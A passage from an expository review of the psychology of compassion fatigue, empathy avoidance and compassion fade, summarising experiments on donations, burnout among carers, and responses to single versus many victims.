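The evidence so far concerns people who are trying to feel more, but an American trial also shows what happened to people who only heard about suffering day after day. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) asked 57 adults to listen to 24 true stories about people such as orphaned children, adults with cancer and homeless veterans. After a short reminder of each story, participants could give up to $100 of their study earnings to a charity that helped that person. They also rated their tenderness, distress, how much they blamed the person for the misfortune and other reactions, which the team combined into one score for compassionate feelings.

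The team then randomly assigned the participants to one of three groups for four weeks. All of them heard one of the stories every day. One group only listened, which took about two minutes. A second group meditated on the person in the story for about 20 minutes, with instructions to stay open to the suffering without being overwhelmed by it. A third used a saltwater nasal spray that they believed contained oxytocin, a hormone that the researchers told them increases compassion. Afterward everyone heard the 24 stories again and could donate again.

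In the group that only listened, compassionate feelings fell by 0.53 standard deviations and donations by 0.67, which the team had not expected. In the meditation group, compassionate feelings rose and donations stayed about the same. The meditators ended up donating about $8 more than the listeners, with an uncertainty range of $2 to $14.

Exhaustion does not easily explain the fall among the listeners, who listened for only two minutes a day and did not have to wash, feed or comfort anyone. Repetition without fatigue was apparently enough to lower both what they felt and what they gave. However, they could not help the people in the stories during those weeks, and each listener heard the same 12 stories repeatedly over the month. They may have tired of those stories but still been able to respond to new ones.

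The group with the spray also heard a story every day, but neither their feelings nor their donations fell detectably, so exposure alone may not explain the decline. Expecting to become more compassionate may have been enough to prevent it. But with 18 people in each of those two groups, the difference could also be chance.

The meditators reported more compassionate feelings than the people with the spray and donated about $6 more, but the difference in donations could easily have been chance. In the scanner, they showed a clear increase in medial orbitofrontal cortex activity only compared with the listeners. The increase was larger in people whose compassionate feelings had grown more, but it had no detectable link with how much more they gave. The researchers had asked the meditators not to meditate while they listened, so the results can't simply come from applying the technique in the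 scanner, as they might in the Zurich experiments.

### Burnout and empathy: which comes first?

Several surveys of doctors and students have found less empathy among those with more burnout. Burnout may drain empathy, as the name compassion fatigue suggests. Or doctors with little empathy may burn out because they find patients tiresome and get little thanks from them. Bad working conditions may also cause both.

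The last possibility can produce a correlation between burnout and low empathy on its own. In an invented example, nurses on a well-staffed ward average 20 for burnout and 115 for empathy, while those on an understaffed ward average 28 and 108. Within each ward, the burnt-out nurses are no less empathetic than their colleagues. A survey that combines the wards will still find that burnout and low empathy are correlated, although neither has caused the other.

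To find out whether burnout or low empathy comes first, researchers would have to measure the same staff several times. If burnout comes first, nurses with high burnout in January should lose more empathy by June than colleagues who started with the same empathy but less burnout. If low empathy comes first, burnout should grow mainly in nurses who had little empathy in January. A single survey can't show which came first, and most of the studies behind the published rates are single surveys.

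Single surveys can still cast doubt on the idea that empathetic people are the most at risk. Graves and colleagues describe a study by Rayner and colleagues of 190 social workers and psychologists, about 30% of whom met the criteria for secondary traumatic stress. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants with less empathy had a higher risk of it. In another survey, of 182 health professionals, those who managed emotions well had less compassion fatigue. Klimecki and Singer could accept both results, since they expect people who feel warm concern and can handle their own distress to last. But a general empathy score can mix shared pain with concern, so the surveys don't show which of the two protects people.

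Strain can weaken a carer's response within a day, as it did in the tired residents in Jerusalem, but the drop should pass with sleep. Carers also report brief lapses of empathy, especially when they have worries of their own, and regard them as normal. Baum, whose work Graves and colleagues discuss, thinks these lapses can themselves cause distress. Distance helps a therapist cope, but much of her self-respect depends on being present for her clients, so she feels guilty about the distance that protects her.

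### Hours, staffing and the suffering itself

Workload and exposure to suffering usually come together, because a nurse with more patients both works harder and sees more pain. The research on New York social workers partly separates the two. Exposure to the disaster was associated with secondary trauma but not with burnout. Secondary trauma was also lower among social workers with a supportive workplace, so even this harm depends partly on the employer.

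Several of the risk factors that Graves and colleagues list concern the organization of the work. Longer hours are associated with more emotional exhaustion, and lack of support from managers adds to the risk. Other risk factors concern what carers face, such as critically ill patients, conflict with families and breaking bad news. In a survey of dietitians, those with high-risk workloads had more secondary trauma than the others, and those who felt better supported had less burnout.

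Length of service should help show whether exhaustion builds up with each sufferer or comes from a bad workplace. If it builds up, the longest-serving staff should be the worst off. As this predicts, the dietitians with more than five years in the job had more burnout and secondary trauma than those with fewer. But other research finds more compassion fatigue among less experienced health workers. Perhaps new staff have not yet learned to cope, or perhaps those who could not cope left before they became experienced, which may also explain the nurses' ratings of pain.

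Being prevented from giving care would connect the two kinds of cause. A nurse who knows that a dying man should have someone beside him, but who has eleven other patients to see, suffers because of both his need and the lack of staff. Researchers call this moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it. This implies that carers are harmed most by suffering they can't respond to. Ashar's listeners, whose feelings weakened as they heard about people they couldn't help, may have had a mild form of moral distress, although nobody asked them whether they felt thwarted.

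These causes would also act at different points between need and help. A staff shortage raises the burden of helping without weakening a nurse's response to need, so her help should return as soon as colleagues arrive. Repeated exposure or lasting distress would lower her gain, which extra colleagues would not restore at once. This division would fit Wynn's claim that time away helps burnout more than compassion fatigue. If that claim is right, only compassion fatigue would count as drift, since it would remain after rest. But Wynn based the claim on an analysis of how authors use the terms, not on tests of nurses before and after time off.

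### Remedies for the carer and for the workplace

Wu and Lu reviewed 29 studies of compassion fatigue in social workers and found that few had tested any particular remedy. In a Spanish survey of 270 people, social workers who looked after themselves more, in private and at work, had less compassion fatigue. An American survey of 40 mental health workers and 111 students linked mindfulness, or calm attention to the present, with less compassion fatigue. Neither survey shows that these practices help, because people who work shorter hours may have more time for them and would probably be less exhausted anyway.

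Compassion training has better evidence, because researchers have compared trained people with others over time. Ashar and colleagues cite research in which it eased burnout among medical staff, but their own participants, like those in Zurich, were volunteers who were not responsible for the people in the stories. The training also takes time that exhausted people may lack. Ashar's volunteers were paid a dollar for each day they completed, yet they did their 20 minutes on only about 21 of the 28 days. Singer warns against promises of quick results from a weekend course or a few minutes with an app, and reports that some changes in her project took six to nine months of daily practice.

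*Prevention and Management of Compassion Fatigue in Clinical Nurses* recommends that individuals, teams and organizations act together. The invented nurse from earlier shows why training alone may not be enough. Her urge to help was 6, and she stopped helping when the burden rose from 4 to 7. A course that raises her gain by a tenth lifts her urge to 6.6, still below the burden. If enough new staff were hired to lower the burden to 5, she would help the patient even if her gain had slipped to 0.9.

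## Avoidance: turning away from suffering that would hurt or cost

A nurse with eleven other patients may feel for a man in pain but have no time to sit with him. The next day she can spare herself the upset by not looking closely as she passes his bed. She may have turned away because she would still feel as much as ever if she stopped and looked, though to an observer she seems to have got used to his pain or run out of compassion.

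In *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014), the Stanford psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that how much empathy people feel depends partly on what they expect it to bring them, though they may not be aware of this. He adds in *Empathy Is a Moral Force* that the limits of empathy often reflect people's motives rather than their capacities. If he is right, giving people a reason to care could reverse some of the decline that researchers attribute to years of exposure.

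### What draws people toward empathy and away from it

Much of the evidence suggests that empathy is automatic. Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, and adults start to copy another person's expression within a fraction of a second. Yet people feel less for members of a rival group than for their own. Zaki explains this by proposing that several motives strengthen or weaken empathy.

The simplest reason to avoid empathy is that sharing someone's suffering feels bad. Empathy can also cost money, because a person who feels sorry for a beggar may end up giving him some. It can interfere with competition too, as it would for a football player who shared the pain of everyone he tackled. Zaki makes a similar point about surgeons, who might be unable to operate if they felt each cut.

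Other motives, such as the desire for closeness, lead people to engage with others' feelings. In an experiment by Stanley Schachter, students who expected painful electric shocks preferred to wait with other people, but only if those people were going to be shocked too. Another motive is the pleasure of sharing someone's happiness. In another experiment, people were more willing to help when they expected to see what difference their help made.

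Reputation also affects how well people read others. Women were better than men at reading other people's thoughts and feelings only when researchers presented the task as a test of empathy. In a separate experiment, the difference disappeared when researchers paid participants for accuracy. This is good evidence that people don't always use the ability they have, although reading a feeling correctly is different from sharing it.

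People can act on these motives by avoiding the situation, shifting their attention, or reinterpreting the suffering. In one study, passersby kept farther away from an unstaffed charity table when it displayed a picture of a suffering child than when the child looked healthy. Someone who can't keep away can look at the floor, or decide that the sufferer is exaggerating or is to blame.

But people who avoid requests for help aren't necessarily avoiding empathy, as Zaki acknowledges. When a Swedish retail chain installed recycling machines that let customers donate their bottle deposits to charity, people recycled less. They may have wanted to avoid feeling sorry for anyone, or they may just have disliked refusing.

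### A homeless man's two appeals

Shaw, Batson and Todd (1994) tested the motive more directly in *Empathy Avoidance*. They let people choose which of two appeals from a homeless man to hear, one designed to arouse empathy and one not. Some participants knew they would soon have a chance to help him and that helping would demand a lot of them. A second group expected helping to demand little, and a third did not know that anyone would ask them to help.

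Participants who expected a demanding request chose the moving appeal less often than either of the other groups. A request alone did not put people off, since those who expected a small one were more willing to listen. Participants made their choice before they heard the man, so they were avoiding a feeling they had not yet had. Habituation can't explain that, because it requires earlier exposure.

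The choice does not show exactly what they wanted to avoid, since someone who expects a demanding request may distrust a moving story as a sales pitch. Even so, the result fits Batson's view, stated elsewhere, that concern for another person can be unwelcome even when it isn't painful, because it makes one want to help.

### One child or eight

The usual explanation for compassion fade, the weaker response to larger numbers of victims, is that emotions respond to individuals and not to groups. Cameron and Payne, in *Escaping Affect* (2011), proposed that people could feel more for a group but hold back because they expect the feeling to overwhelm them or cost them money. Of the 22 studies they found that showed the effect, 15 had asked participants for a donation.

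They first checked whether helping a group seems more expensive than helping one person. They asked 61 students to read about the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, and showed them pictures of either one child or eight. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the cost of helping at 3.31 on average for one child and 4.47 for eight.

In the first experiment, 120 students read the same text and saw either one child or eight, with names and ages. Half expected only to report their feelings later, while the other half also expected to say how much they would donate. Everyone then answered nine questions about compassion.

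Students who expected no request reported more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected a request reported less compassion for the eight, but about the same for the single child. Expecting a request therefore removed the extra compassion for the larger group. Among these students, compassion for eight children was lower than for one, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

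Cameron and Payne also asked how distant the students felt from the children, who they thought was responsible for helping, and whether their help would make a difference. None of these answers changed with the number of children or the request. But one of the nine compassion questions was about whether it was appropriate to give money. A student who didn't want to pay could have scored lower on that question without feeling any less compassion.

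The second experiment tested whether holding back emotion takes skill. Sixty students, all expecting to be asked for money, saw one, four or eight children. For a minute they moved a slider between 1 and 11 to show how upset they felt. Then they filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find it to manage their emotions.

Students who were good at managing their emotions were less upset by larger groups than by smaller ones, while students who were bad at it showed no detectable difference. The gap between the two kinds of student became clear only after about 30 seconds, but feelings toward the larger groups never rose and then fell. Cameron and Payne infer that the skilled students prevented the feeling from developing, rather than suppressing it afterwards.

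This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's because the researchers could not assign students to be skilled or unskilled. The skilled students were also slightly more upset on average, although that difference could be chance. If the difference is real, part of the effect may come from an unusually strong response to a single child, which holding back would not explain. Being upset is closer to personal distress than to concern, so these ratings don't show whether the students cared less about the children.

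In the third experiment, Cameron and Payne told half of the 112 students to look at the pictures in a detached way, thinking about technical aspects and trying to feel nothing. They told the other half to let their feelings come without trying to get rid of them. As before, the students saw either one child or eight and expected to be asked for money.

Among students told to stay detached, distress over one child rose during the minute, while distress over eight stayed flat. Among students told to let their feelings come, it rose at about the same rate for one child and for eight. Because the researchers assigned these instructions at random, they could conclude that trying not to feel can produce compassion fade, though this doesn't show that people usually try not to feel. Surprisingly, the detached students were not reliably less upset than the others, whether they saw one child or eight,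 so the result depends on comparing the gaps between groups.

Pooling the three experiments, the researchers found a large effect (0.79) where their theory predicted compassion fade and almost none (−0.08) where it didn't. But several of the crucial results only just reached statistical significance, and all the participants were students at one American university. Other teams would need to repeat the experiments with larger groups before anyone could rely much on the results.

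If the theory is right, the burden of helping can also affect how much need a person notices. This complicates the four steps from need to help, in which burden matters only after a person has noticed a need and responded to it. Suppose that the invented nurse notices a need of 6 with a gain of 1, but helping would be a burden of 7. She does not help, and is left with an unpleasant urge of 6. If she glances at the patient so briefly that she notices a need of only 3, she still does not help, but feels half as bad. An observer might conclude that she did not help because she felt little, but the burden of helping caused both the weak feeling and the decision not to help, and her gain did not change.

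### Two decks of cards

People may avoid empathy even when nobody will ask them for anything. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) introduced a card game to test this, the empathy selection task. On each turn, participants choose between two decks and then see a photograph of a person. One deck comes with an instruction to feel what the person feels and describe it, and the other with an instruction to stay detached and describe the person from outside. Participants know they won't have to help.

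In the first study, 56 people made 40 choices each, with photographs of child refugees. Participants had to wait ten seconds before submitting an answer, so choosing the detached deck didn't get them through the game much faster. They still preferred it, as did the 47 people in a second study with unlabeled decks.

Describing a child's feelings in writing may simply be harder than stating the child's age and sex. In the third study, 196 participants therefore wrote three words about an adult's emotion whichever deck they chose. The only difference was that the empathy deck's instructions were to share the emotion as well. Participants again chose the empathy deck less than half the time. Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, Cameron and colleagues found that people consistently preferred to avoid empathy.

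Participants also rated the decks for effort, frustration and how well they had done. Those who found empathy harder and more unpleasant, and who thought they were bad at it, tended to avoid it more. In Medical Xpress' *Empathy often avoided because of mental effort* (2019), Cameron said people usually assume that others stifle empathy because it is depressing or expensive, but his participants mainly wanted to avoid the mental effort.

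People might call a task hard to excuse themselves for not doing it, so a correlation can't show whether effort causes avoidance. The team therefore changed participants' opinions of their own ability. According to Pacific Standard's *Empathy Is Too Much Work for Many of Us*, the team told some participants that they had scored in the top 5% at the empathy task, and others that they had done superbly at the detached one. In 24 further choices, the first group no longer avoided the empathy deck, and they rated empathy as less taxing than before.

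Both groups received praise, so flattery alone doesn't explain the result. Confidence may have made empathy easier, but people who have just learned that they are unusually empathetic may also want to live up to it, which would be a reputational motive. Either way, they were already able to empathize and needed only a reason or some encouragement.

The card game mainly tests affective empathy, because it instructs participants to share a feeling. *Caring is Costly* reports that people also avoided compassion, or concern for the person, and found it more taxing than either empathy or detachment. They avoided it less when the person in need was close to them. In the final study, which used richer and more immersive pleas for help, participants still preferred to escape compassion, but no more than they preferred to escape detachment, so they may have wanted to get away from the plea altogether.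 In these studies, avoidance weakened or disappeared under some conditions, but people did not show a clear preference for caring about strangers.

Klimecki and Singer, by contrast, think compassion protects carers from exhaustion. Both views could be right, because compassion, like exercise, could take effort to begin and still leave a person feeling better. The women in Zurich had also practiced for a day, and practice may make compassion less effortful. Choosing a deck is a poor guide to what someone would do beside a hospital bed, because ignoring a photograph harms nobody.

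### How to tell avoidance from habituation

Avoidance and habituation can produce the same results in a survey. In both cases, people with more exposure report weaker feelings, show smaller reactions and perhaps give less. Suppose two hospital volunteers react 40% less to their thirtieth patient than to their first. One has habituated. He still looks at every patient for ten seconds but reacts less to what he sees. The other avoids looking. She reacts as strongly as ever for each second she looks, but now looks for six seconds instead of ten. If both had to look for ten seconds, he would still react 40% less than at the start, while she would react as much as she did to her first patient.

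The two explanations make different predictions in other situations as well:

| Situation | Habituation | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| A first encounter with suffering | Full response | Weak response if the person expects it to hurt or cost |
| Helping becomes free and easy | Response stays weak | Response recovers |
| The person can't look away | Response stays weak | Response recovers, unless the person finds another way to escape |
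| The person gains a reason to empathize | Little change | Response recovers |
| Return to work after a long holiday | Response recovers, at least partly | Response stays weak if the work is as hard as before |

In the second test, researchers could attribute a response that stayed weak to habituation only if helping took little time, effort or money and the suffering was easy to bear. Participants in the card game did not have to give any money, but they still avoided empathy because it took effort. A nurse may also turn away from a patient she could easily help if the sight of his wound upsets her.

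Forcing people to look is also an imperfect test, because they can still change how they interpret what they see. Zaki describes a 1966 experiment by Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons in which people watched someone receive electric shocks. Those who expected to go on watching judged the victim more harshly than those who expected the shocks to end soon. Unable to leave, they may have made the suffering easier to watch by deciding that she deserved it. So researchers should ask what viewers think of the victim as well as how much they feel.

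Zaki cites doctors' muted brain responses to needles as an example of avoiding pain. But the researchers didn't vary the doctors' motives, so habituation is just as possible. Even if the doctors had learned to control their feelings, that wouldn't show they were avoiding pain, because a doctor can control her feelings to concentrate on the patient, which should help him, or to escape from him, which probably won't.

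### Why one escape can lead to another

Avoidance can grow because it prevents the exposure through which habituation weakens a response. Someone who helps only to end their own distress, a motive that Batson and Shaw (1991) describe, can also end it by walking away. The relief can make them more likely to walk away again, which psychologists call negative reinforcement.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A man passes a charity collector outside the station every morning, and each encounter causes him 5 points of discomfort. Crossing the road would spare him this but cause 3 points of inconvenience, and he has never tried it. Then roadworks force him to use the other side for a week. Each morning he sees the collector in the distance, feels relieved, and raises his estimate of the value of crossing by a fifth of the gap between that estimate and 5.

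| Morning | Estimated value of crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 (just under) |
| 5 | 3.4 |

By Friday his estimate exceeds the nuisance of crossing, so he keeps crossing after the roadworks have gone. Meeting the collector would upset him as much as before, so his gain has not changed. But the same need now moves him to act less than it did, and this change will last, so it is drift.

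This learning does not correct itself. If a friendlier collector replaced her, the man would not find out. He also gets no chance to get used to the encounter, or to discover that giving a little makes him feel better. Someone whose first attempts at helping went well could learn a habit of helping in the same way, because helping would have brought the relief.

Avoidance may develop even without relief from distress. Cameron and colleagues quote the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 principle that when two actions have been rewarded equally often and equally well, an animal gradually learns to choose the one that takes less work. If a nurse's patients thank her equally for brisk and attentive visits, she may drift toward brisk ones even if she never found the attentive ones painful.

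The experiments on avoidance don't test whether it grows in this way. Shaw and colleagues offered people one choice between two appeals, and Cameron and Payne measured distress for a minute. The first studies with the card game had 40 choices in a single sitting, and the researchers compared the overall share of empathy choices with chance. Comparing the first ten choices with the last ten would be a start, although people might also turn to the easier deck out of boredom. A better test would follow new hospital volunteers for a year, recording how long they spend with each patient and how strongly they respond when they stop to see one.

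The trial by Ashar and colleagues, with its month of sad stories, lasted long enough but was not designed to separate the two explanations. Responses weakened less in people given the nasal spray than in people who only listened, but the spray group may have paid closer attention because they expected to become more compassionate. Nobody recorded how closely either group listened.

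## Mass suffering: the number of victims and the passing of time

People who read that ten thousand others are hungry often respond less than they would expect to, and sometimes less than they would to one hungry child. This is called compassion fade. Psychic numbing is a broader term for indifference to the suffering of large numbers of people. According to *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026), Robert Lifton coined the term to describe the lack of emotional response to the mass deaths at Hiroshima.

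The public can also lose interest in a disaster that goes on for years, but this may not be the same numbness that people feel toward large numbers of victims.

### Three curves

If every life is worth the same, saving 10,000 people should matter 10,000 times as much as saving one. *Psychic Numbing*, a web page by Arithmetic of Compassion, makes an exception for killing that threatens to wipe out a whole people, when each further life may be worth more than the one before.

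People's feelings seem to follow a flatter curve. The same page compares this to eyesight, since nobody can see the difference between 30 lit candles and 31. A simple example of such a curve is the square root of the number of lives, which gives 10,000 lives only 100 times the weight of one. On that curve, the first life at risk adds 1 to the total and the 88th adds about 0.05, so the 88th person counts for about a nineteenth as much as she would alone.

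Sometimes the curve is even flatter. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which people would pay about the same to protect 2,000 migrating birds as 200,000. Under the square-root curve, they would pay ten times as much to protect the larger number.

On a third, collapsing curve, the total value falls as the number of lives grows. The table compares the three curves, assuming the collapsing one loses 5% each time the number of lives doubles.

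| Lives at risk | Proportional | Flattening (square root) | Collapsing (−5% per doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.51 |

Someone on the flattening curve undervalues large groups but would still rather save 10,000 people than one, while someone on the collapsing curve would care more about the one. The 5% rate roughly matches the donations in one of the Swedish experiments below, but that experiment tested groups of at most eight children, so the last two rows are a guess.

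Most of the evidence comes from donations, which are an imperfect guide to how much people value lives. A student with $10 to spare can give at most $10 however many children are hungry, so a gift that stays the same may reflect her budget rather than her feelings. But her budget would not explain a smaller gift when more children need help.

### One child or two

*Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) tested how early the fall begins. In the study, 208 Swedish students read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl at risk of starvation, or Moussa, a nine-year-old boy in the same danger, or both. Choosing an amount from 0 to 70 Swedish crowns, they said they would give an average of 37.7 to a single child and 26.3 to the pair. They also felt slightly better about giving to one child (3.7 against 3.3 on a scale from −1 to 5).

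With real money, the gap was much smaller. Another 168 students had just earned 70 crowns for filling in a survey and could donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. They gave an average of 24.5 crowns to one child and 21.5 to two. That difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is used to check whether two children attract less, but not whether they attract more.

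In a further experiment, 107 students each saw 24 appeals showing one, two or eight children. Their gifts averaged 24.9 crowns for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Activity in the cheek muscle that people use to smile was highest for one child and much lower for two. Activity in a muscle linked to unpleasant feelings did not change reliably with the number of children.

Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that people give less to groups because they lose a pleasant feeling. They doubt Cameron and Payne's proposal that people are mainly holding back painful feelings, because unpleasant feelings did not fall as the number of children rose and did not predict how much people gave. However, the students rated how they felt about donating, and the researchers accept that activity in the smile muscle may reflect how good the students expected helping to feel. A student could look forward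 less to helping two children and still be just as concerned about them.

The effect also depends on whether the children seem to belong together. The researchers divided 131 students into five groups and asked how much they would give:

| Children in the appeal | Average offer (crowns) |
|---|---|
| One child | 31.8 |
| Two unrelated children | 25.9 |
| Eight unrelated children | 20.0 |
| Two children of one family | 32.9 |
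| Eight children of one family | 32.1 |

Students may have offered more to the family of eight than to eight unrelated children because people can feel for a family as they do for one person. But they also thought the family needed more help (3.8 against 2.9 out of 5), and they saw the family together in one photograph, while the unrelated children each had their own. Either difference could also have raised the offers, and each group had only about 26 students.

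The same team looked for a similar effect in decisions about deaths. They asked 559 students in Oregon to choose between two plans for dealing with a train that was leaking a toxic chemical. Plan A had equal chances of causing 40 or 60 deaths, and plan B had equal chances of causing 150 deaths or none. About half the students chose B. In another version, B's better outcome was one death, that of a named engineer, instead of none. Only 34% chose B in this version, although its expected number of deaths rose from 75 to just 75.5. When the better outcome was the deaths of three named engineers, 40% chose B, but the increase from 34% could be due to chance.

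The team takes this as evidence that people are most reluctant to lose a single identified person. But B also no longer offered a chance of no deaths, which many students had said attracted them. A version with one unnamed death would have shown how much the engineer's name and photograph mattered.

### Does the fade hold up?

*Helping one or helping many* (2019), a meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, combined 41 studies with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. People said they were less willing to help when there were more victims, and they also helped less. They expected less pleasure from helping and thought their help would achieve less. But the number of victims had no significant effect on empathic concern.

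The name "compassion fade" fits this result poorly. If the result is right, people give less to large groups mainly because they expect less from giving, while their concern for the victims stays much the same. The meta-analysis suggests a more complicated chain, in which the expected pleasure and impact of giving also affect concern. The evidence for that chain is correlations between these measures, which is weaker than evidence from an experiment that changes them one at a time.

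*Epidemiology of compassion*, a review of research on what makes people compassionate, reports that willingness to help fell more sharply with the number of victims when the threat was severe and the harm was certain. So compassion may fade most in the emergencies where people most need help.

Researchers also distinguish identified victims, whom an appeal presents as particular people with names or faces, from statistical victims, whom it presents only as numbers. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, argued that only a single identified victim attracts extra help. According to Västfjäll and colleagues, people in their research gave far more to one sick child than to a group of eight that included the same child, though the child and the group needed the same sum.

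Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tried to correct the imbalance by teaching people that donors favor identified victims over statistical ones. Those who learned this gave less to an identified victim but no more to statistical victims, so the lesson reduced giving overall. The researchers concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for identified victims without producing any for statistical ones.

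Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that the 2007 appeals differed in more than the number of victims. The appeal about a single child had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help her. The other used bullet points, included adults, and had no picture or explanation of how the money would help. Donors could have preferred the first for any of these reasons.

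Hart and colleagues therefore wrote new appeals. In their first experiment, 924 Americans read about one struggling mother, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother together with the millions. In the second, 1,085 people read the same description of either Rokia or girls across Kenya. Feelings, donations, willingness to volunteer and support for government aid did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. Participants donated by promising a share of a prize they might win, and people may behave differently with money they already have.

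Closer replications of the original studies have also failed to find the effect. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues. Whether victims were identified or statistical explained none of the variation in the results, and the upper limit of the margin of error was 0.3%. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 people online and found no evidence that people would give more to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

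The identified victim effect could still exist but be too small for most experiments to detect. Hart and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put it at only 0.05, and their own experiments had a good chance of finding an effect only if it was at least 0.11. An effect of 0.05 might matter to a charity that writes to a million people, but it can't explain why the world neglects a famine.

There is somewhat more support for the idea that adding statistics to a victim's story can reduce giving. Lee-Robbins and Adar report that in research by Small and colleagues, people who saw figures alongside an identified victim gave almost as little as those who saw only the figures. In their own experiment, 460 people watched one of three videos about hunger and displacement in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long. One showed photographs and stories of particular people, one showed charts, and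 one combined the two. Viewers could give away any part of a $2 bonus, and gave an average of $1.02 after the stories, $0.86 after the charts and $0.75 after the combination.

Only the difference in giving between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant. Viewers' sympathy and other feelings did not differ overall between the videos, and how upset they were explained little of the difference in giving. The stories also described several people, so the experiment compared stories with figures, not one victim with many. Still, in this recent test with real money, the figures seem to have lowered giving without making people care noticeably less.

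### A drop in the bucket

Statistics about mass suffering might put donors off by making a gift look useless. If $10 feeds one child for a week, it does as much good whether she is the only hungry child or one of a million. But people seem to respond to the share of the problem that a gift solves, which is all of it in the first case and a millionth in the second. Psychologists call this false sense of futility pseudoinefficacy.

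Markowitz and colleagues told 181 American students that a hurricane had destroyed the breeding platforms of some wood storks, and that local groups wanted to rebuild 450 of them. Some students read that the population was 1,100 storks and others that it was 25,000, so the same 450 were either 41% or about 2% of the total. Students who did not consider themselves environmentalists would give $14.46 on average in the first case and $9.49 in the second. Environmentalists would give about the same in both, $18.08 and $19.00. There were only 57 environmentalists, though, and the difference between the two kinds of student was statistically reliable for willingness to volunteer but not for donations.

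Sometimes a small donation really is futile. If an operation costs $300,000 and nobody else contributes, a $10 gift pays for nothing, so a donor who expects others not to give has a sensible reason to hold back. The stork case is different because each new platform helps some birds, however many others have none.

In the four steps from need to help, a sense of futility can stop a donor at the weighing step, even if she responds strongly to the need. David DeSteno, a psychologist who studies compassion, thinks the effect goes further, and says in Northeastern University's *Here's the secret to unlocking our compassion* that people who feel unable to ease mass suffering try not to feel anything.

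DeSteno and his colleague Daniel Lim found that compassion fell as the number of victims grew among people who had experienced little adversity, but rose among those who had experienced more. People in the second group were also more confident that they could help. Other differences between the two groups might explain that result, but the John Templeton Foundation's *The paradox of our collapsing compassion* reports that the researchers also convinced some participants that their help for victims of the war in Darfur would make a tangible difference. Those participants' compassion no longer fell as the number of victims grew.

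A sense of futility does not explain every case. In the first Swedish experiment, students thought a gift to two children was slightly less likely to make a difference than a gift to one (4.1 against 4.4 out of 5), but this did not account for their smaller offers. The difference between one child and two may be too small to make anyone despair, unlike the difference between one and a million.

The number of victims can have the opposite effect when people judge what a government should do. Hart and colleagues cite research in which Americans supported welfare policies more after reading about many poor people than after reading about one. Perhaps a story about one poor person leads readers to blame him. Readers may also think that a government, unlike a single donor, can help millions.

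Donors may also judge numbers better when they can compare them. A reader who sees only an appeal for eight children has nothing to compare it with, but seeing an appeal for one child next to it makes the difference obvious. In *Compassion for all*, Meier used data from GoFundMe, a fundraising website that shows many appeals at once, and found that appeals for larger groups raised more money. He controlled for the type and description of each appeal, but a larger group also has more friends and relatives who might donate, so comparison may not fully explain the result.

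### When a disaster lasts

Västfjäll and colleagues note that Hurricane Katrina brought in more than $4 billion in donations, although the damage came to more than $250 billion. They think sudden disasters attract help because they have a clear beginning and end and the news is full of vivid stories about particular people. Chronic hunger has neither advantage. Yet *Epidemiology of compassion* reports that in the meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, helping was not significantly related to how likely the suffering was to continue or recur. An earlier dissertation by Lunt (2016) did find that the identified victim effect was stronger for problems that did not recur.

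The war in Syria shows how quickly the public can respond again after years of news coverage. In September 2015, in the war's fifth year, newspapers published a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned. Lee-Robbins and Adar write that the picture aroused empathy for Syrian refugees that earlier coverage had not. According to Arithmetic of Compassion, donations to the Red Cross also spiked, but the world still did not act together to address the crisis.

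If years of bad news had used up people's concern, the photograph should not have moved them so much. Habituation fits better, since a strong new stimulus can bring back a weakened response. But many donors had perhaps never paid much attention to the war, so their response may never have weakened. The picture also arrived with a burst of news about the war and showed one child, so it changed both the amount of news people saw and the number of victims they were thinking about.

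The same difficulty arises when donations decline. Suppose that a charity raises $1 million in the first month of a famine and $200,000 in the second, with an average gift of $50. The number of gifts has fallen from 20,000 to 4,000, and each of the following changes could produce exactly that fall:

| | People who see the news | Share who give | Gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
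| Second month: less coverage | 200,000 | 2% | 4,000 |
| Second month: most willing donors have already given | 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Second month: concern has faded | 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 4,000 |

When donations fall because of reduced coverage, the share of the audience who give stays the same, so a charity that knows the size of the audience can recognize the cause. It should still ask why fewer people saw the news. Editors may have dropped the story, or readers may have started avoiding it because it upset them.

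The other two changes are harder to tell apart. The charity could look only at people who did not give after the first appeal, but they were probably less willing from the start and would respond weakly to the second even if nobody's concern had changed. The same selection problem makes it hard to compare veteran nurses with recruits.

A fair test would randomly assign people to hear about a famine every day for a month or to hear nothing, then ask both groups for money for the first time. The trial by Ashar and colleagues came fairly close. All participants could give both before and after a month in which some of them heard sad stories, so having already given can't easily explain why only the listeners' gifts clearly fell.

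Outside the laboratory, attention and giving seem to go together. *Epidemiology of compassion* describes research on the 2016 wildfire in Fort McMurray, Canada. People who followed the fire on social media were nearly twice as likely to help as those who did not. The news may have moved them to help, but people who already cared had more reason to follow it. Those who used social media were also more likely to know someone affected.

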